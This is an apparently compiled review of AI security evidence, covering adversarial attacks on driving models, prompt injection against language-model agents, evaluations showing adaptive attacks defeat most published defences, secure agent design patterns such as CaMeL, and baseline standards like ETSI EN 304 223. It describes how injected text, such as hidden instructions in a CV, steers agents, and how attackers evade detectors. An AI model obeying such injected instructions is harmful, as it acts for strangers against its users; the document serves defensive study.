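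Memory can't be the whole explanation either. The one car without it resisted all six versions of the attacks, and the car that failed to detect the stop sign was one of the three that had it. Wang and colleagues suggest memory only as a possible major factor, and the rest of the explanation is guesswork because they couldn't inspect the cars' internal systems.

Other parts of a driving system can counteract an attack on its model. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks in a simulator on three complete, unmodified driving programs from a public competition. Some attacks made a program's model steer the wrong way, but the car stayed on course because the controller smoothed out the command, or because a rule replaced the model's direction when it pointed too far from the next GPS target. Attacks that made the car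 stop carried over between programs more often. The programs had no comparable safeguard against these attacks, perhaps because designers usually treat an unexpected stop as the safe mistake.

### When one model does the driving

In 2022, Shen and colleagues wrote that industry overwhelmingly built driving systems in separate stages and used *end-to-end* models, which turn camera input into driving decisions with one learned system, only for demonstrations. That has since changed. For example, the chipmaker NVIDIA now publishes Alpamayo, a family of driving models that take in images and text and produce written reasoning and a path for the car.

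Removing the tracker and the hand-written rules might also remove their protection, but this may depend on the design, since "end-to-end" covers many. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that such systems still have internal structure, but that developers train the parts together around the final driving behaviour. Researchers therefore have to measure whether these systems absorb an error, because they can't tell from a diagram.

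The measurements so far are mixed. *Off the Rails* (2026) reports a printed pattern that succeeded against all four end-to-end planners on one recorded drive. Across all the drives in the dataset, a pattern of this kind barely affected one of the planners, although direct changes to the digital image still badly degraded that planner's performance. *AD²* (2026) found that disturbing only some camera frames made end-to-end systems drive significantly worse in a simulator. An attacker who could hide a stop sign only some of the time would probably fail against a car that remembers stop signs.

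Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, tested three vision-language models in a simulator, with an altered advertisement placed beside a pedestrian crossing or a motorway. The models recommended the attacker's chosen action, such as accelerating towards the pedestrian, in 73.5% to 76.0% of frames, compared with 3.8% to 6.3% without the attack. These rates are again per frame and don't count crashes. The errors lasted 6.2 to 7.8 frames in a row at half-second intervals, long enough for a car at 30 km/h to travel at least 25 metres. They would also outlast the tolerance of a tracker that allows for two seconds of missed detections.

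The best evidence that errors can build up comes from Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonBreak*. They left the images unchanged and garbled the text that two Alpamayo models receive, with changes such as odd capitals and scrambled letters, as a faulty speech recogniser might. In tests of single predictions, with many attempts allowed, they pushed the planned path significantly off course in 33.6% of cases for the older model and 11.5% for the newer one. When the models drove in a simulator, with one random corruption at each step and no search for an effective one, the rates were 72% and 48%.

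Those pairs of figures aren't directly comparable, because a success while driving meant a sustained deviation at any point in the drive. Still, the driving test used the weaker attacker, and there is a plausible explanation for the difference. A small deviation moves the car, so the camera records a slightly different scene, which the next prediction is then based on. A test on separate pictures can't capture this effect.

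Checking the models' written reasoning wouldn't reliably catch the problem either, because the path sometimes changed a lot while the reasoning changed little. A simple filter that removed stray symbols and corrected words against a short list reduced the rate at which attacks changed the older model's reasoning from 83.6% to 42.8%. A short list is enough because people say few things to a car's navigation system, so the filter would be useless for a general chatbot. Teymoorianfard and colleagues didn't test the filter against attackers who know how it works.

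### Realistic threat models and the case for component tests

In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues objected to tests detached from any real attacker. They found that well over fifty papers on defences assumed much the same opponent, who receives a random picture and may change it only slightly. They looked for a real product whose attacker would have to make unnoticeable changes, but found no compelling example. They asked researchers to start from attacks on real systems, and to explain why the product they had in mind could tolerate any loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs.

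They also showed that a defence can fail when the attacker follows different rules. The best defence at the time for a standard set of handwritten digits had survived many attempts to break it with small changes. It failed completely when they altered only the empty background, with no limit on how visible the changes were, and left the digits readable. With even less effort, an attacker can submit ordinary, unaltered pictures until the model gets one wrong. Many of the defences made this attack easier because they lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures.

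Co-author Ian Goodfellow partly disagreed, as the paper records. He regards the study of small changes as basic research that may matter for security later, and argues that errors that are easy to find and repeat deserve more weight than their frequency suggests.

The history of attacks on stop-sign detection supports Goodfellow's argument. According to Shen and colleagues, a 2017 paper told readers not to worry about such attacks on self-driving cars, but two teams demonstrated physical attacks on object detectors the following year. System tests in 2022 and 2023 found that the published attacks hardly ever made a car run a stop sign, but redesigning the attacks was enough to change that. Component tests had already shown the weakness in the detectors.

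Component tests are also quick. The car park study needed more than two hours per car for three runs of each attack, and Wang and colleagues calculate that 30 runs would take at least ten hours, by which time the daylight would have changed. A developer can run a detector on thousands of stored pictures overnight after every update, even before there is a car to put it in. Wang and colleagues say their criticism doesn't make model-level scores worthless.

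A poor component score, such as the classifier's 21.40% under attack in the BSI and ZF audit, is therefore a reason to test the rest of the car, but it doesn't reliably predict how often the car will do something dangerous. It can greatly overstate the danger, as it did for most of the hiding attacks. Component scores can also understate the danger, because they leave out what an attacker can do with the system around the model. For example, a detector that reports a fake sign in only one frame out of twenty may score well, but if the car remembers signs, a single detection may be enough for the attack to succeed.

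Some attacks target components other than the detector. Shen and colleagues point to the channel that delivers map updates to self-driving cars and the link that lets a remote operator take control, and they found no work on either in their survey. Someone who tampered with either could misdirect a car even if its vision model read every sign correctly.

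## Evidence from language-model applications and agents

In a car, a model's mistake must pass through the tracker and the brakes before it can cause a crash. An AI agent built on a language model may have much less between the model's mistake and the harm. If the model in an email assistant outputs a command to forward a message, ordinary software forwards it. Prompt injection exploits this. It is the hardest current test for security measures that ignore the use case, because it threatens every application that reads text from strangers and nobody has found a way to eliminate it within the model.

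### Why a model confuses data with instructions

Web developers once had a similar-looking problem with SQL, the language that programs use to query databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types SQL into a form field meant for a surname, and the database runs it. Developers can prevent this with a *parameterised query*, which fixes the command in advance and passes the surname separately, so the database never treats the surname as part of the command.

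In December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's NCSC, warned security professionals in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* not to expect a cure for prompt injection like the one for SQL injection. A database handles commands and data differently, but a language model receives the developer's instructions and untrusted text as one sequence of *tokens* (words or parts of words) and predicts the next one. Developers can label a passage as data, but the label is only more tokens. They can also train the model to ignore instructions in such passages, but this only makes the model less likely to follow them.

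David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. A *confused deputy* is a program with special privileges that is tricked into using them for someone who lacks them. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but for a language model, David C recommends reducing the likelihood and impact of an attack. He adds that if an application can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

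### Twelve defences that fit any application

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough test of general defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They attacked 12 published defences, two aimed mainly at jailbreaks and the rest at prompt injection. A developer could add almost any of the 12 without describing what the application is for. In the original evaluations of most of these defences, almost no attacks succeeded, but those evaluations usually relied on a fixed list of old attacks or on weak automated ones.

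Nasr and colleagues instead used adaptive attacks, in which a program proposed a hostile text, observed how the defended model responded, and revised the text. They also held an online competition with over 500 participants.

| Defence | What it does | Adaptive attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting; Prompt Sandwiching | Marks the trusted text; repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% for both |
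| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of attacks | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Also trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Check text with a separate detector | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Also checks text with a separate detector | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model again on a harmless task and flags any action that both runs produce | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

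Against fixed attacks, the success rate had been as low as 1% for the two defences in the first row and 2% for MetaSecAlign.

The detectors failed partly because many successful attack texts looked like ordinary office notes. A detector strict enough to stop them would also stop legitimate notes, and combining several detectors didn't solve the problem. Lists of forbidden phrases do even worse because, as David C points out, an attacker can reword an attack in endless ways. In its Enterprise RAG case study, the Intel team recommended concentrating on the guard software, so it was relying on a kind of defence that a determined attacker can often get past.

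These percentages don't predict how many hostile emails would succeed in practice. The attackers had plenty of computing power, and the program attacking the detectors could see each detector's confidence score, which the sender of a hostile email can't. Nasr and colleagues tested whether the defences could be broken but did not measure how much effort it took. They also used different tests for different defences, so PIGuard's 71% doesn't establish that it is better than the others. But the human competitors, who had limited feedback, collectively succeeded in every one of a selected set of scenarios, while the automated search succeeded in 69%.

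### Injection rates in 2026

AI companies have since worked hard to make their models resist attacks, and some publish the results in *system cards*, which describe how they tested a new model. According to VentureBeat, the February 2026 card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reported that none of 200 attacks succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with additional safeguards. A customer who knew only one of these figures could badly misjudge the risk in another product.

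The average success rate is also hard to interpret because it hides differences between tasks. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed about 86% of the time. The observed rate was still below 86% after 200 attempts, so attempts must have succeeded quickly on some tasks and failed every time on others.

By September the results were much better. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 reports a test by the security company Gray Swan, which selected 1,804 attacks from public competitions. An attacker succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% with 15. With 15 attempts against other companies' models, an attacker succeeded 9.2% of the time against the best one and between 24% and 53% against most of the others. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, which thezvi reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

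Such tests reuse existing attacks, usually written against other models, and a good score can worsen when the collection of attacks grows. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a 2.0% attack success rate for Claude Opus 5 after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's test. The September card, with nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, reports 4.8% for the same model. The newer test also let some requests pass to an older model, so the additional attacks may not explain the whole increase.

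Anthropic also reports tests with adaptive attackers. The attacker had 200 attempts at each scenario in the coding and graphical-interface tests below, and ten in the browser test, which used attacks prepared against an older model.

| Test of Claude Fable 5.1 | Scenarios breached without injection safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared attacks, web browser | 10 of 110 | 0 of 110 |
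| Adaptive attacker, graphical interface | 2 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| Adaptive attacker, coding | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Stronger adaptive attacker, coding | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |

The browser result is encouraging, but zero in 110 is compatible with a true rate of almost 3%, and nobody tailored the attacks to the newer model.

In the last row, the safeguards reduced the share of attempts that succeeded from 56.87% to 12.80% but prevented a successful attack in only two of the 40 scenarios. They would have stopped most attackers limited to one attempt, but hardly any who could make 200. Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test, because Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same 40 scenarios, and real attackers don't usually know the target so well. An operator can also make repeated attempts harder. David C recommends watching for failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably have to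 refine an attack before it works. This doesn't help if the attacker can practise on a private account first.

The same test showed a problem that a test of the model alone would have missed. Fable 5.1 has a safeguard that detects requests related to hacking and passes them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which received about 64% of requests in the stronger coding test. Without the injection safeguards, every successful attack came through Opus 4.8, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a breach. The comparison isn't quite fair to Opus 4.8, which may have received the more dangerous requests, but the safeguard against hacking requests had still opened a route for injection attacks.

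### When the attacker improves too

Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, tested whether the good scores meant developers had solved prompt injection. Their attacker, built at Google DeepMind, consists of 16 AI agents that work in pairs, share notes and can make 320 attempts in total. The team wrote 100 scenarios in which the hostile text contains instructions for a harmless but unrelated action. For example, a user asks the model to book a tutor, and the hostile text contains an instruction to record a blood pressure reading.

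| Model under attack | Scenarios in which it resisted every attempt |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% each |

All of these results come from attacks by Gemini 4 Argon, the strongest attacker in the study. Gemini 4 Argon resisted all of the weaker Gemini models for 150 attempts, but its resistance score after 150 attempts was 87% when the attacker also ran on Gemini 4 Argon. A resistance score therefore depends partly on the attacker, and it may fall when a better attacking model comes out, even if the defended product hasn't changed.

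Kurakin and colleagues switched off the protections that Google adds around its models, so the table doesn't describe Google's products. They tested harmless actions to separate a model's ability to ignore a stranger's instructions from its ability to recognize dangerous actions. But a model may agree more readily to record a blood pressure reading than to steal a password. The researchers add that listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals are routine steps that together can make up a ransomware attack.

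Model-level defences have improved enough since 2025 to matter a great deal in ordinary use, but not enough for an application in which a single successful injection would be a disaster. Kurakin and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't rely on hardening the model alone.

### Designs that limit a fooled model

An engineer can instead assume that the model will sometimes follow a stranger's instructions, and design the application so that this causes little harm. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) strictly requires that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger an action with harmful effects. David C passes on a simpler rule from a discussion on X, that a model reading somebody's text should have only that person's privileges. Under that rule, an assistant that reads mail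 from strangers would have only the tools a stranger could have.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns for doing this.

| Pattern | Restriction | What an injection can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Trigger an action on the list, if the injection is in the request itself |
| Plan then execute | The model commits to a list of actions before it reads untrusted data | Change the content of an action, such as the text of an email |
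| Map-reduce | A separate copy of the model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | Falsify the answer about that document |
| Dual LLM | One model has tools but never sees untrusted text; another reads the text but has no tools | Falsify what the second model returns |
| Code then execute | The model first writes a program, which then handles the untrusted data | Change the content that the program passes along |
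| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Distort whatever the model extracted from the prompt earlier |

Every row has an entry in the last column because each pattern prevents some outcomes entirely but leaves others possible. Whether the remaining outcomes matter depends on the application.

### Worked example: choosing whom to interview

One of the paper's ten case studies is an assistant that reads job applications. Suppose an employer has 200 CVs and wants a shortlist of ten. The simplest design puts the job description and all the CVs into one prompt. An applicant can hide an instruction in a CV in tiny or white text. The instruction could promote that applicant, and it could also tell the model to ignore everyone who has worked for a certain company.

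In a second design, software compares the CVs with the job requirements by numerical similarity and returns the closest matches. The language model doesn't read the CVs, so it can't follow instructions in them. But the employer will probably want a summary of the best candidates, and the model has to read their CVs to write it. An attacker can get into that group by copying the wording of the public job advertisement.

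The map-reduce pattern allows more flexible criteria. The model first turns the job requirements into a list of things to score, without seeing any CV. A separate copy of the model then reads each CV and returns only numbers. Ordinary software adds up the numbers and sorts the applicants. A hostile CV can inflate its own score but can't affect anyone else's, because no other copy reads it and a number can't carry instructions to the next stage.

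This limits the damage in a way that one can calculate. If the shortlist has *K* places and *m* applicants cheat, each cheat can take at most one place, so

$$\text{places left for honest applicants} \geq K - m$$

With ten places and three cheats, at least seven places go to honest applicants, in the order they would have had anyway. In the first design, one cheat could have rewritten the whole list. This guarantee holds however clever the hidden text is, but if ten applicants cheat, they could take all ten places.

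The summary comparing candidates requires the dual LLM pattern. A model that never sees the CVs writes a sentence with a blank for how many more years of experience one candidate has than another. Models without tools extract the years from the CVs, and a program subtracts them and fills in the blank. A malicious CV can still make the model that reads it report a false value, such as twenty years of experience, so Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest showing the user where each value came from.

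For this employer, the remaining risk seems tolerable because applicants could always lie on a CV and the interviewer will meet them. If an insurer used the same design to score claims and automatically paid those with a high score, one inflated score would be a successful theft. The pattern would still prevent one claim from affecting another, but it wouldn't prevent the harm the insurer cares about most.

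### CaMeL and the cost of restrictions

CaMeL, the best-known design of this kind, follows the code-then-execute pattern. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich described it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Suppose a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to the boss. The model writes a short program from that request alone. The program reads the calendar, has a model that has no access to tools format the entries, and emails the result to the boss's address. Text in a calendar entry can't add a step or change the recipient, because the model has already written the program.

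It could still change the body of the email, so CaMeL also records where each piece of data came from and checks every tool call against a policy. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that these checks treat the language model as a black box, so they don't depend on its ability to recognise an attack. For example, a policy might forbid sending anything from the personnel files to an outside address. An ordinary sandbox that permits email would let through a plausible message containing those files, but a check on the data's origin could stop it.

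The same paper criticises CaMeL's use of a restricted form of Python, because some of its features make it hard to prove where information can flow. It proposes a simpler, purpose-built language. Each organisation also needs its own policy. The software that enforces it can be the same in a hospital and a bakery, but the hospital has to decide which records may go to which people. Kurakin and colleagues mention research on having a language model draft such policies, which could save work, though the drafts would need checking.

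Restrictions also make agents less useful, especially when the next step depends on what the agent has just read. In the case study of a database assistant, the safer design prevents the model from using the results of one query to decide whether to run another. The safest design for a coding agent shows it only a strictly formatted description of outside software, without the explanations and examples that programmers normally rely on. Asking the user to approve each risky step preserves more of the agent's abilities, but tired users approve things they shouldn't. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues conclude that developers can secure agents built for a particular application but cannot yet secure general-purpose agents.

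The case studies are arguments on paper and did not include attacks on working versions. *AutoDojo* (2026) provides some experimental support. It used an adaptive attacker with a small number of queries and found that some defences still gave protection, especially those built into the system around the model. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a harder test for CaMeL and similar designs, with 97 tasks and 629 security cases. Its attacker knows the policy, tries to disguise where a text came from, and may try to talk the user into approving an action. According to the paper, it was not yet known as of June 2026 whether these designs would survive a strong attack of this kind. A guarantee like the one for the shortlist follows from the design, but programmers can still make mistakes in building it, and users can still approve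 an action they should have refused.

### The case for general defences

Most applications won't get a careful design. A small shop that connects an agent to its inbox in an afternoon won't write a data-flow policy, and it may never have heard of prompt injection. Whatever protection it has will come from the model and the company that hosts it.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose half of all injection attempts succeed against an unprotected model. If one developer in ten adopts a design that stops every harmful injection, and attacks are spread evenly, the overall rate falls from 50% to

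$$0.9 \times 50\% = 45\%$$

If the model's developer instead reduces the success rate to 5% for everyone, application developers don't have to do anything. A payments company would still want the design, because a 5% success rate is far too high when each success can empty an account. But a regulator who cares about the total number of victims should want the better model first.

Google already applies a general defence of this kind. When its Gemini assistant detects malicious content in a user's email, it warns the user and leaves some or all of the content out of its answer. The user doesn't have to configure anything or describe what the mailbox is for. But Gemini sometimes can't use any of the user's content, so a stranger might be able to block a summary by sending a hostile message. For most people, keeping their mail private is worth that drawback, but it might not be for a hospital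 that uses summaries to find urgent messages.

Like a shared component analysis, a general defence can fail in every application that relies on it at the same time. Anthropic points out that an attacker doesn't have to choose a victim, because one email sent to a thousand inboxes can compromise every agent that summarises it. If a malicious text gets past a popular model, it may work in thousands of applications on the same day. Applications that limit what the model can do would suffer less damage.

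### What a pattern leaves to the application

Design patterns are fairly general. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues didn't write theirs for any one product, and the dual LLM pattern appears in five of their ten case studies, from a booking assistant to a coding agent. A standard could therefore include a pattern, and companies in different industries could share software that implements it.

To apply a pattern, a developer needs to list the texts in the application that nobody should trust and the actions that could do harm. These lists can differ greatly between applications. A furniture shop's chatbot reads the company's own documents, which are fairly safe, and takes questions from the public, who may be hostile. In an email assistant, the user has no reason to attack, and the danger comes from the documents. A general rule to trust the user and distrust the documents would therefore be almost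 the opposite of what the shop needs.

A general standard can still require the developer to draw up the lists. The OWASP AI Exchange comes close to this by telling developers to ask what a model can read, disclose, modify or trigger, and with whose privileges. Experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked frameworks for agents' permissions third among their priorities for AI security.

A requirement to draw up the lists is also easier to check than a success rate. An assessor can use the two lists to trace whether any untrusted text reaches a model that can carry out a harmful action. The answer stays valid until somebody changes the application, for instance by giving the agent a new tool, whereas a certificate that a model resists 99% of injections could be out of date as soon as a stronger attacker appears.

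## Baseline standards that apply to every use

EN 304 223, the baseline standard that ETSI announced in January 2026, consists largely of requirements to make lists, keep records and assess risks. The same text applies to a hospital's chatbot and a bank's fraud detector, and it doesn't set a maximum error rate, a query limit or any other numerical threshold. A company that follows it may still set such limits, because several provisions require it to work out what its own system needs.

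### What EN 304 223 covers

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) covers AI models and systems intended for deployment, including generative AI. It excludes systems that academics build only for research. Its 13 principles are organized by five phases of a system's life cycle, and each principle has several numbered provisions, 72 in all.

| Phase | Subjects of the principles | Provisions |
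|---|---|---|
| Design | Staff awareness; secure design; threats and risks; human responsibility | 26 |
| Development | Assets; infrastructure; supply chain; documentation; testing | 31 |
| Deployment | Communication with users | 5 |
| Maintenance | Updates; monitoring | 8 |
| End of life | Disposal of data and models | 2 |

ETSI marks requirements with "shall" and recommendations with "should". Of the 72 provisions, 49 contain a requirement and 23 contain only recommendations. Some of the recommendations are important. Developers must put everything they release through a security assessment, but ETSI only recommends using independent testers and testing again after a major update. A carmaker that retrained its sign reader could argue that it didn't have to repeat the tests.

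The European standard started as a voluntary British code. Cadzow, who chairs ETSI's AI security committee, says in the presentation *Polish presidency AI workshop* that the UK government held a public consultation on a code of practice for AI cyber security, and that ETSI based an earlier specification, TS 104 223, on it. *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, by the trade association techUK, traces the standard to that code and to guidelines from the NCSC and its US counterpart CISA, and reports that the UK will update its code to match. The standard's definition of end-users still refers to "the voluntary Code".

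ETSI adopted the standard in December 2025 and gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standard. Companies don't have to follow the standard. Its entry in the Estonian standards body's catalogue, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EVS, 2025), lists no directive or regulation, so following it doesn't seem to give a company a presumption of compliance with any EU law.

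The European standard keeps the provisions of ETSI's TS 104 223 almost unchanged. TS 104 223 listed 21 outside documents, including NIST's attack taxonomy and the OWASP AI Exchange, as necessary for applying it, but the European standard lists them only as helpful reading. Compliance is now easier to define because it depends on the provisions alone, but the provisions are much less detailed than those documents.

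### Who has to do what

ETSI divides most of the work among three groups. *Developers* create or adapt a model or system, *system operators* deploy it and keep it running, and *data custodians* control who may use the data and keep it intact. One organisation can belong to all three. A hospital that adapts a language model to summarise patients' notes is both a developer and an operator, even if another company trained the model.

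Dividing duties between developers and operators should reduce the risk that each leaves security to the other. Developers must tell operators about any threat they can't resolve, and operators must tell users. Operators must test a system before deploying it, with the developers' support, and anyone who plans to use a released model must rerun its evaluations. But the division is incomplete, because "Developers and/or System Operators" must build the technical measures for human oversight that serves to control a risk. A supplier and its customer can each read that duty as the other's.

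### What an assessor can check

The provisions differ in how much an assessor has to know about the use. The sample below covers the range, but it isn't random, so it doesn't show what share of the 72 provisions falls at either end.

| What the provision requires | What an assessor has to know about the use |
|---|---|
| Release cryptographic hashes of model components | Nothing |
| Publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities | Nothing |
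| Record where public training data came from | Nothing |
| Control attacks through an online interface, for example by limiting access | How many queries honest customers need |
| Give "proportionate" protection to confidential data and weights | What a leak would cost |
| Give the system only the permissions it needs | What the system does |
| Match the intended use to the sensitivity of the training data | What the use is, and who sees the outputs |
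| Withstand adversarial attacks | Which attacks to expect, how strong, and how many failures are tolerable |
| Choose controls in view of cost and corporate risk tolerance | What the operator stands to lose, and how much of that it accepts |

The first three provisions don't depend on how a system is used, but some of them do little on their own. ETSI requires developers to release a hash, the fingerprint of a model file, but no provision explicitly requires operators to compare it with the file they receive. ETSI also doesn't require a signature, so an intruder who can replace the file on a developer's website may be able to replace the hash beside it.

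The provision on adversarial attacks is the most important one in the table and the hardest to assess. It is even less specific than the worst-case requirement in the BSI and ZF audit because it specifies no error rate. Two assessors could test the same sign reader, one with rain and the other with projected gradient descent, and reach opposite verdicts without either misreading the standard.

Under the last row of the table, an operator must apply controls to the risks it has found, but may consider their cost and its own tolerance for risk. Two banks could therefore run the same loan model, protect it very differently and both comply. That may be reasonable if the bank bears the loss, but it is less reasonable for a car, because the people at risk include pedestrians who never agreed to the carmaker's risk tolerance.

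Still, a general rule can work well if it makes a company re-examine its own use of a system. ETSI requires developers and operators to repeat their threat modelling whenever they introduce or update a setting or configuration option. If a carmaker connected an approved sign assistant to the cruise control, that would probably count as a configuration change even though the model stayed the same, so the carmaker would have to reconsider who might attack the sign reader and why. ETSI didn't need to know anything about cars to write that rule. An assessor can easily check that the carmaker held the review, but needs to know about cars to judge its quality.

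### One provision, four systems

ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a companion to TS 104 223, suggests how to meet each of that specification's provisions in four example systems. One provision limits an AI system's permissions on other systems to those it needs and requires a risk assessment of those permissions.

| Example system | What the guide suggests |
|---|---|
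| Chatbot built on another company's language model | Restrict its access to, say, a booking system; consider what would happen if it used its connections in the wrong order; ask a security specialist what harm its permissions could do |
| Fraud detector trained on transactions | Feed it only the data it requires; check the side effects if its predictions trigger automatic processes |
| Language model sold through an online interface | Test how added tools such as calendars and email work together, for example whether they expose confidential data |
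| Open language model from a small organisation | Do much the same as the large provider, within the organisation's resources |

The same sentence in the standard therefore leads to quite different work for the two systems. For the chatbot, the guide nearly provides the list of harmful actions that a developer needs for a secure design pattern. For the fraud detector, the sentence mainly concerns the data going in and the decisions coming out.

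But the four examples differ mostly in the kind of AI and the developer's place in the supply chain. The chatbot example covers a large company answering routine questions, a small shop tracking orders, a hospital giving health advice and a local council handling planning applications. The advice on permissions is the same for all four organisations, although a chatbot that cancels the wrong hospital appointment could do far more harm than one that loses track of a parcel. The guide leaves readers to do most of the work of adapting the standard to a particular use.

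Another provision, on functions that a system doesn't need, shows how much can depend on that last step. The guide suggests removing features such as location-based predictions from a fraud detector that analyses only transactions. A page earlier, it discusses the risks of giving the fraud detector new tables of risk by location. Both passages can be right, because a bank may or may not use location to spot fraud, but readers can't tell from the term "fraud detector" which applies.

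According to the guide, "regularly" can mean continuously or daily for high-risk systems and once a year for low-risk ones.

### The missing test method

The guide doesn't explain how to verify that a company has met a provision. ETSI left that to another document, TS 104 216, which the European standard cites for guidance on evaluating and validating AI systems. TS 104 216 was still in development when techUK wrote about the standard in January 2026, and ETSI doesn't seem to have published it since.

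Until it appears, "complies with EN 304 223" can mean anything from a thorough independent audit to a form the developer filled in. This is awkward for buyers, because the guide advises them to ask cloud and model providers for evidence of compliance with TS 104 223. If a provider has no such evidence, a small team can, according to the guide, read the provider's documentation and record its own conclusions on a wiki page.

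ETSI published another assessment specification, TS 104 008, in January. ETSI (2026) says it sets out a method for automated, continuous assessment of AI systems that change through updates and retraining, and that it covers quality, safety and transparency as well as security. It could help an operator repeat a check after each update, but someone would first have to decide what counts as passing.

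EN 303 645, an older ETSI standard, suggests that the gap can be filled. It sets a baseline for consumer devices that connect to the internet, such as cameras and smart speakers. The Future of Privacy Forum's *ETSI’s consumer IoT cybersecurity ‘conformance assessments’* describes the method for assessing devices against it. The standard's best-known rule forbids a default password shared by every unit, which a tester can check in much the same way on a doorbell or a fridge. A comparable test for "withstand adversarial AI attacks" would be much harder to write, so TS 104 216 will probably have to leave some values for the developer to justify. A test method also can only establish whether products comply, not whether compliant products suffer fewer attacks.

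### NIST's difficulty with priorities

NIST has tried to rank general measures by importance. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) builds on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which groups the outcomes a security programme should achieve under six headings: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. For each outcome, the draft profile adds considerations specific to AI. It covers securing AI systems, using AI in defence, and countering attackers who use AI. The draft was meant for any organisation, and its examples of AI systems to secure range from restaurants forecasting demand to power grids balancing loads.

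The draft also gave each outcome a priority from 1 (high) to 3 ("foundational") in each of the three areas. The draft received more than 1,400 comments. In April 2026, NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) set out four options for the priorities, and NIST preferred to remove the priorities. One reason was that priorities may differ between healthcare, retail and critical infrastructure. NIST added that ranking can work well in a profile for one sector, but is difficult in a profile for a technology that so many different organisations use.

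This supports the view that a general standard can list what to consider but not what to do first. It isn't decisive, because NIST had other reasons too. AI changes so quickly that a ranking can become outdated, and the rankings in two profiles may conflict when an organisation combines them. Most of the comments on the subject also seem to have been requests for clearer levels and definitions rather than for no priorities at all.

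The same essay also contains evidence for the other side. The draft often told readers that "standard cybersecurity practices apply", meaning that AI made no real difference. NIST's example is that encrypting a model's weights is no different from encrypting any other stored data. Commenters found the phrase ambiguous, and NIST proposed to reword it, but some protections still don't need to account for how a system is used, or even for the fact that it contains AI.

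The profile isn't finished. In November 2026, NIST's project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, listed the profile's status as "Reviewing Comments". The "SI" in the new name comes from "Super Intelligence", the term the page now uses for AI.

### Do baselines reduce attacks?

EN 304 223 is too new to have a track record, so the best evidence comes from older baselines for ordinary computer security. The UK's Cyber Essentials scheme certifies organisations that have five technical controls: firewalls, secure configuration, user access control, malware protection and security updates. The government's overview, *Cyber Essentials scheme*, describes it as suitable for organisations of any size in any sector and reports that organisations with the controls make 92% fewer insurance claims.

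A government speech, *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, treats this figure as proof that the scheme works. It is encouraging, but it isn't proof, since organisations choose whether to get certified, and those that do may have been more careful from the start. An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose uncertified organisations make 10 claims per 1,000 a year and certified ones make 0.8, which is 92% fewer. If the certified organisations would have made only 2 claims per 1,000 without the controls, the controls reduced their claims by

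$$1 - \frac{0.8}{2} = 60\%$$

That would still be a large benefit from five fairly simple measures, but much less than 92%.

NCSC's *Cyber Essentials FAQs* describes a case that partly avoids this problem. A wealth management company required more than 2,800 partner businesses to get Cyber Essentials Plus, a version with independent testing, and saw around 80% fewer incidents. The partners didn't volunteer, so their own caution can't explain why they got certified. But there was no comparison group, so incidents may have fallen for another reason, such as other security measures introduced at the same time.

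The government also commissioned an evaluation. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Urges Organizations to Get Cyber Essentials Certified* reports that 82% of the scheme's users were confident that the controls protect against common threats, and 80% believed that the controls help reduce their risks. These are opinions from people who had paid for certification, and they are weak evidence of how many attacks the controls stopped.

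In *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls*, Badva, Das Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) used fault trees, which are diagrams of how events combine to cause an incident, to find the points at which a control could have stopped a cyber attack. They found that the five controls could protect against most attacks in the initial phase. Once an attacker got further into an organisation's systems, the organisation might also need back-ups, security awareness, and logging and monitoring. This analysis explains how the controls can help, but a control that would stop an attack in a fault tree may fail in practice if someone has configured it badly.

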